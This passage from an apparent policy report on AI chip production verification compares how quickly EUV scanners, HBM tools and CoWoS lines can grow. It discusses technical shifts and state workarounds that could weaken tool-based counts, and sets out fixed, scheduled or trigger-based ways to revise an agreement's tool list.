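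Upgrades to existing scanners are harder to forecast. Dassen said they give customers extra capacity quickly and without more floor space. ASML's revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter, €400 million more than it had predicted, mainly because of upgrades. If ASML made every installed scanner 13 percent faster, the ceiling would rise by 13 percent, but a register that listed only machines and locations would not show the increase.

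### How quickly each class can grow

The delivery times and growth rates below combine figures from earlier sections with Wang and colleagues' forecasts for DRAM. The EUV growth rate is based on an assumed total of about 340 scanners worldwide in mid-2026, including those out of service.

| Tools or production line | Time to add capacity | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | New orders wait until at least 2028, then months of installation | About 23 percent a year in 2027 and 2028 |
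| Etch and deposition tools | About 12 months for delivery, or 9 from AMEC | No good estimate |
| DRAM wafer lines | Two to three years if they need a new fab | 13 percent in 2027 and 17 percent in 2028 |
| Via lines for HBM | 9 to 12 months for delivery and testing (2023 figure) | Sixfold in HBM wafer capacity at CXMT in 2026 |
| Stack bonders | About three months for a small order | Possibly threefold at SK hynix in early 2026 |
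| CoWoS lines | Shorter than for a fab, especially with reused equipment | 69 percent at TSMC in 2025 |

These differences help explain why the packaging shortage eased first. TSMC could expand CoWoS packaging by two-thirds in a year because the process is simpler than making logic chips and some of the machines already existed.

Memory is a partial exception. Bonders and via etchers are among the quickest tools to obtain, but memory will probably stay scarce for years because making the underlying DRAM wafers requires cleanrooms. DRAM wafer capacity is growing more slowly than the world's stock of EUV scanners. Memory makers can still raise HBM output by diverting wafers from ordinary DRAM, which makes phones and PCs more expensive. HBM could therefore become easier to get while memory as a whole remains scarce.

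Patel's forecast that EUV will replace memory as the limit by 2028 or 2029 is plausible, but the date depends on memory makers finishing their fabs on time. A year's delay would keep memory as the limit for longer and leave some new scanners without a fab to go into.

### Technical changes that would weaken a count

| Change | Status in late 2026 | Count it would weaken |
|---|---|---|
| High-NA EUV | In production at Intel; Samsung plans to start in 2028 and TSMC around 2030 | Standard EUV scanners |
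| Chinese EUV scanner | Reported prototype | ASML's sales records |
| Chinese HBM production | Growing quickly from a low base, with poor yields | Foreign sales records for stacking tools |
| AI chips without HBM or CoWoS | Huawei's 950PR in mass production | Via etchers, stack bonders and CoWoS lines |
| Hybrid bonding | In use for some logic dies, while SK hynix still buys older bonders for HBM4 | Thermocompression bonders |
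| Panel-level packaging | CoWoS still on TSMC's roadmap for the largest packages in 2028 | Packaging capacity measured in wafers |

High-NA scanners can print some layers in one pass where a standard EUV scanner would need two. Suppose a future wafer needs 30 standard EUV passes, ten of them for five layers that the fab prints twice. If a High-NA scanner prints those five layers, the wafer needs only 20 standard passes, so the same standard scanners can support 50 percent more wafers. An inspector who counted only the standard scanners and still assumed 30 passes would set the ceiling on wafer output too low.

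The move to High-NA EUV scanners is unlikely to affect most AI chips soon. 张 reports in *阿斯麦Q2业绩全面超预期，再度上调全年指引，2027年低NA EUV产能增加30%* that Intel uses High-NA for certain layers of some laptop processors made in Oregon. With today's 6-inch masks, a High-NA scanner can print only half the usual area in one exposure, which is awkward for the very large dies in AI chips. ASML and TSMC want to solve this with 12-inch masks. Huang (2026) reports in *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target puts High NA EUV suppliers on the clock* that TSMC plans a pilot line for the masks by 2031 and full readiness by 2033. An agreement could allow for the change from the start by listing all EUV scanners and recording each one's type.

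China's EUV prototype, which Reuters reported in December 2025, would matter more because it could end ASML's monopoly. But CNAS notes that Beijing has often exaggerated its progress in chipmaking equipment, and Epoch AI, in its study of Huawei, expects China to have no useful advanced lithography until after 2030.

Chinese HBM is already changing the DUV route. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. They estimate that 35 percent of CXMT's HBM dies pass testing on the wafer and 70 percent of output survives stacking and packaging, which makes the overall yield about 25 percent.

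Patel and colleagues thought that SMIC's logic dies in 2026 would be enough for about 17 times as many chips as China's own HBM. If we average the capacity at the start and end of each year, CXMT would process about 4.4 times as many HBM wafers in 2028 as in 2026. If its yield also doubled to 50 percent, its output of working HBM would rise about ninefold. That is less than the 17-fold gap, so HBM should still limit the number of Chinese chips that use it in 2028. Epoch AI considers an optimistic case in which China's HBM wafer capacity grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. SMIC's logic could then become the limit around 2030, about when Patel expects EUV scanners to limit production elsewhere.

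Epoch AI also says that by 2028 Huawei's main constraint will begin to shift from HBM to the performance of each chip. This forecast is about the gap between Huawei's total computing power and Nvidia's, and doesn't mean that some other tool will limit how many chips Huawei can make.

Chips without HBM are harder to plan for because any designer can decide to make them. Cerebras, an American company, already sells a wafer-sized processor that keeps its working memory on the silicon and needs neither HBM nor an interposer. Huawei's published roadmap to 2029 lists no other chips with slower memory like the 950PR's, but Epoch AI notes that roadmaps can change in a severe shortage.

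Hybrid bonding joins the copper pads of two dies directly, without solder, and needs different bonders and extremely flat surfaces. It will probably spread as companies stack logic dies, which Nvidia reportedly plans to do in 2028 with its Feynman chips, and Huawei in 2030. A register would miss hybrid bonders if it named only thermocompression bonders instead of covering any machine that joins dies into a stack.

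Panel-level packaging replaces the round wafer under the package with a larger rectangular panel. Its advantage grows with package size. On TSMC's roadmap, packages grow between 2026 and 2028 from 5.5 to 14 times the area a scanner can print at once. A square package of the larger size would measure about 110 mm on each side. A 300 mm wafer holds at most three of these, while a common panel size, 510 by 515 mm, holds 16. An inspector who counted each panel as one wafer would understate output of these packages more than fivefold.

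A more radical change seems unlikely to surprise inspectors. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that a new way of making AI chips without today's enormous fabs would make production much harder to track, but notes that new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett also warns that production would be harder to track if the supply chain spread to more companies, and rates the loss of tracking as difficult to reverse.

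### When a state chooses its route

Most of these changes would happen without an agreement, because companies want cheaper or better chips. But having to declare certain tools would give states some further reason to switch to tools that inspectors don't count. A cap on the declared tools would give them a much stronger reason, because a state that needs fewer of those tools per chip could make more chips without exceeding the cap.

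The most obvious way around a cap on EUV scanners is to make more chips at 7 nanometres with immersion scanners. In the interview, Patel thought it possible but unlikely that the whole industry would do this if EUV ran short. Older chips are worse than their arithmetic speed suggests, because a large model runs on many chips at once. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was using 160 chips to serve one model more than a year ago. Data moves within a chip at tens of terabytes a second or more, but between chips at only about one terabyte a second, so splitting the same work among more, weaker chips wastes time and power. A company would usually reject that loss of efficiency, but a government that wanted computing power outside the agreement might accept it.

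A state could also upgrade its machines to raise output while staying within a cap on their number. A cap on yearly passes would prevent this, but inspectors would need counters on the scanners to enforce it.

Huawei's 950PR gives some idea of how fast a designer can avoid a scarce part. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, and the 950PR was in mass production by the first quarter of 2026, at most 16 months later. Huawei may have started the design before the controls took effect, since it had reason to expect them.

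At CXMT, profit and government policy favour different products. Ordinary DRAM currently earns the company higher margins than HBM, and the prospectus for its stock market listing doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect HBM's share of CXMT's wafers to rise from about 2 percent at the end of 2025 to 20 percent at the end of 2028, partly because they expect the government to push for it. Under an agreement, inspectors could look for similar signs, such as a fab buying tools for a less profitable process when it could get tools for a more profitable one. This wouldn't prove intent, since the company might also be preparing for future shortages.

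### What the American tool lists suggest

The United States first restricted sales of advanced chipmaking tools to all of China in October 2022. About 12 months later, in October 2023, it extended the rules to less precise immersion scanners bound for advanced fabs. About 14 months after that, in December 2024, it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and some of the tools for making it.

Yearly revision was too slow to close the gaps. SMIC and other Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest American and allied suppliers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, according to CNAS. In April 2026, three and a half years after the first rule, a congressional committee was still trying to extend the ban on immersion scanners to all of China.

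An international list would probably change more slowly than Washington's own rules, which it could revise without China's consent. If the draft agreement's executive council had to approve each change to the tool list unanimously, as it would for tool sales, either the United States or China could block an addition that exposed its own fabs.

Advance notice weakens a declaration less than it weakens a ban. Chinese companies stocked up on HBM just before the December 2024 controls took effect. Under a declaration, a fab would have to register a newly listed tool even if it had bought the tool years earlier. However, chips already made with that tool would still fall outside any earlier ceiling.

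### A fixed list, a scheduled review or a trigger

A fixed list of EUV and immersion scanners would avoid repeated negotiations. The forecasts suggest the list would become more informative towards 2030 if lithography became the limit. It would have covered the 950PR, whose logic dies SMIC prints with immersion scanners, although the ceiling on chip output would have been very loose. Its main weakness is that inspectors wouldn't see the other tools a state would need to turn spare scanner capacity into AI chips.

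How much this matters depends on how long the list stays unchanged. If TSMC kept expanding CoWoS at its 2025 rate, its capacity would grow by 70 percent in one year and nearly fivefold in three. The world's EUV fleet would grow by 23 percent in one year and less than double in three. A review every three years would be reasonable for a list of scanners but much too infrequent for a list of packaging tools.

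Scheduled reviews should also treat the list of tools separately from the figures used to estimate how many chips those tools can make, because the figures go out of date sooner. ASML will raise the speed of its main immersion scanners to 330 wafers an hour in 2027, 20 percent more than Fedasiuk and Torres assumed in their estimate for China. TSMC's largest packages will hold about 2.5 times as much silicon in 2028 as in 2026, so the same number of logic wafers will make far fewer chips, each with more computing power. Technical staff could update these figures every few months using a formula agreed in advance, so governments would only have to negotiate the list.

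The third option is to revise the list when chip output and the ceiling no longer match. Inspectors would track the ratio

$$r = \frac{\text{measured output}}{\text{ceiling}}$$

If *r* rose above one, either the list would be missing something or a conversion figure would be wrong. A sharp fall would mean the ceiling had become looser, which is less urgent. An agreed threshold, such as a change of 25 percent in a year, would trigger the review without anyone having to accuse a state of cheating.

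This rule would have worked for Huawei in 2026 if the agreement had listed only HBM tools. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's total output was about six times what Chinese HBM could support. Even a rough count of finished chips would have shown that Huawei was using foreign HBM, making chips without HBM, or both. But the warning would have come late. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting an HBM wafer and finishing the chip, and a review would take longer still.

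A trigger also depends on accurate chip records. A state that hid extra chips would keep the ratio below one, so inspectors would also need warning from toolmakers. ASML's order book could give them a year or more of notice for EUV scanners, but Hanmi delivers its bonders in three months, which would leave little time to negotiate. For tools that arrive this quickly, the technical body could require sales notices as soon as a supplier first shipped a new type to an AI chip plant, and let governments vote later on whether to keep it on the list.
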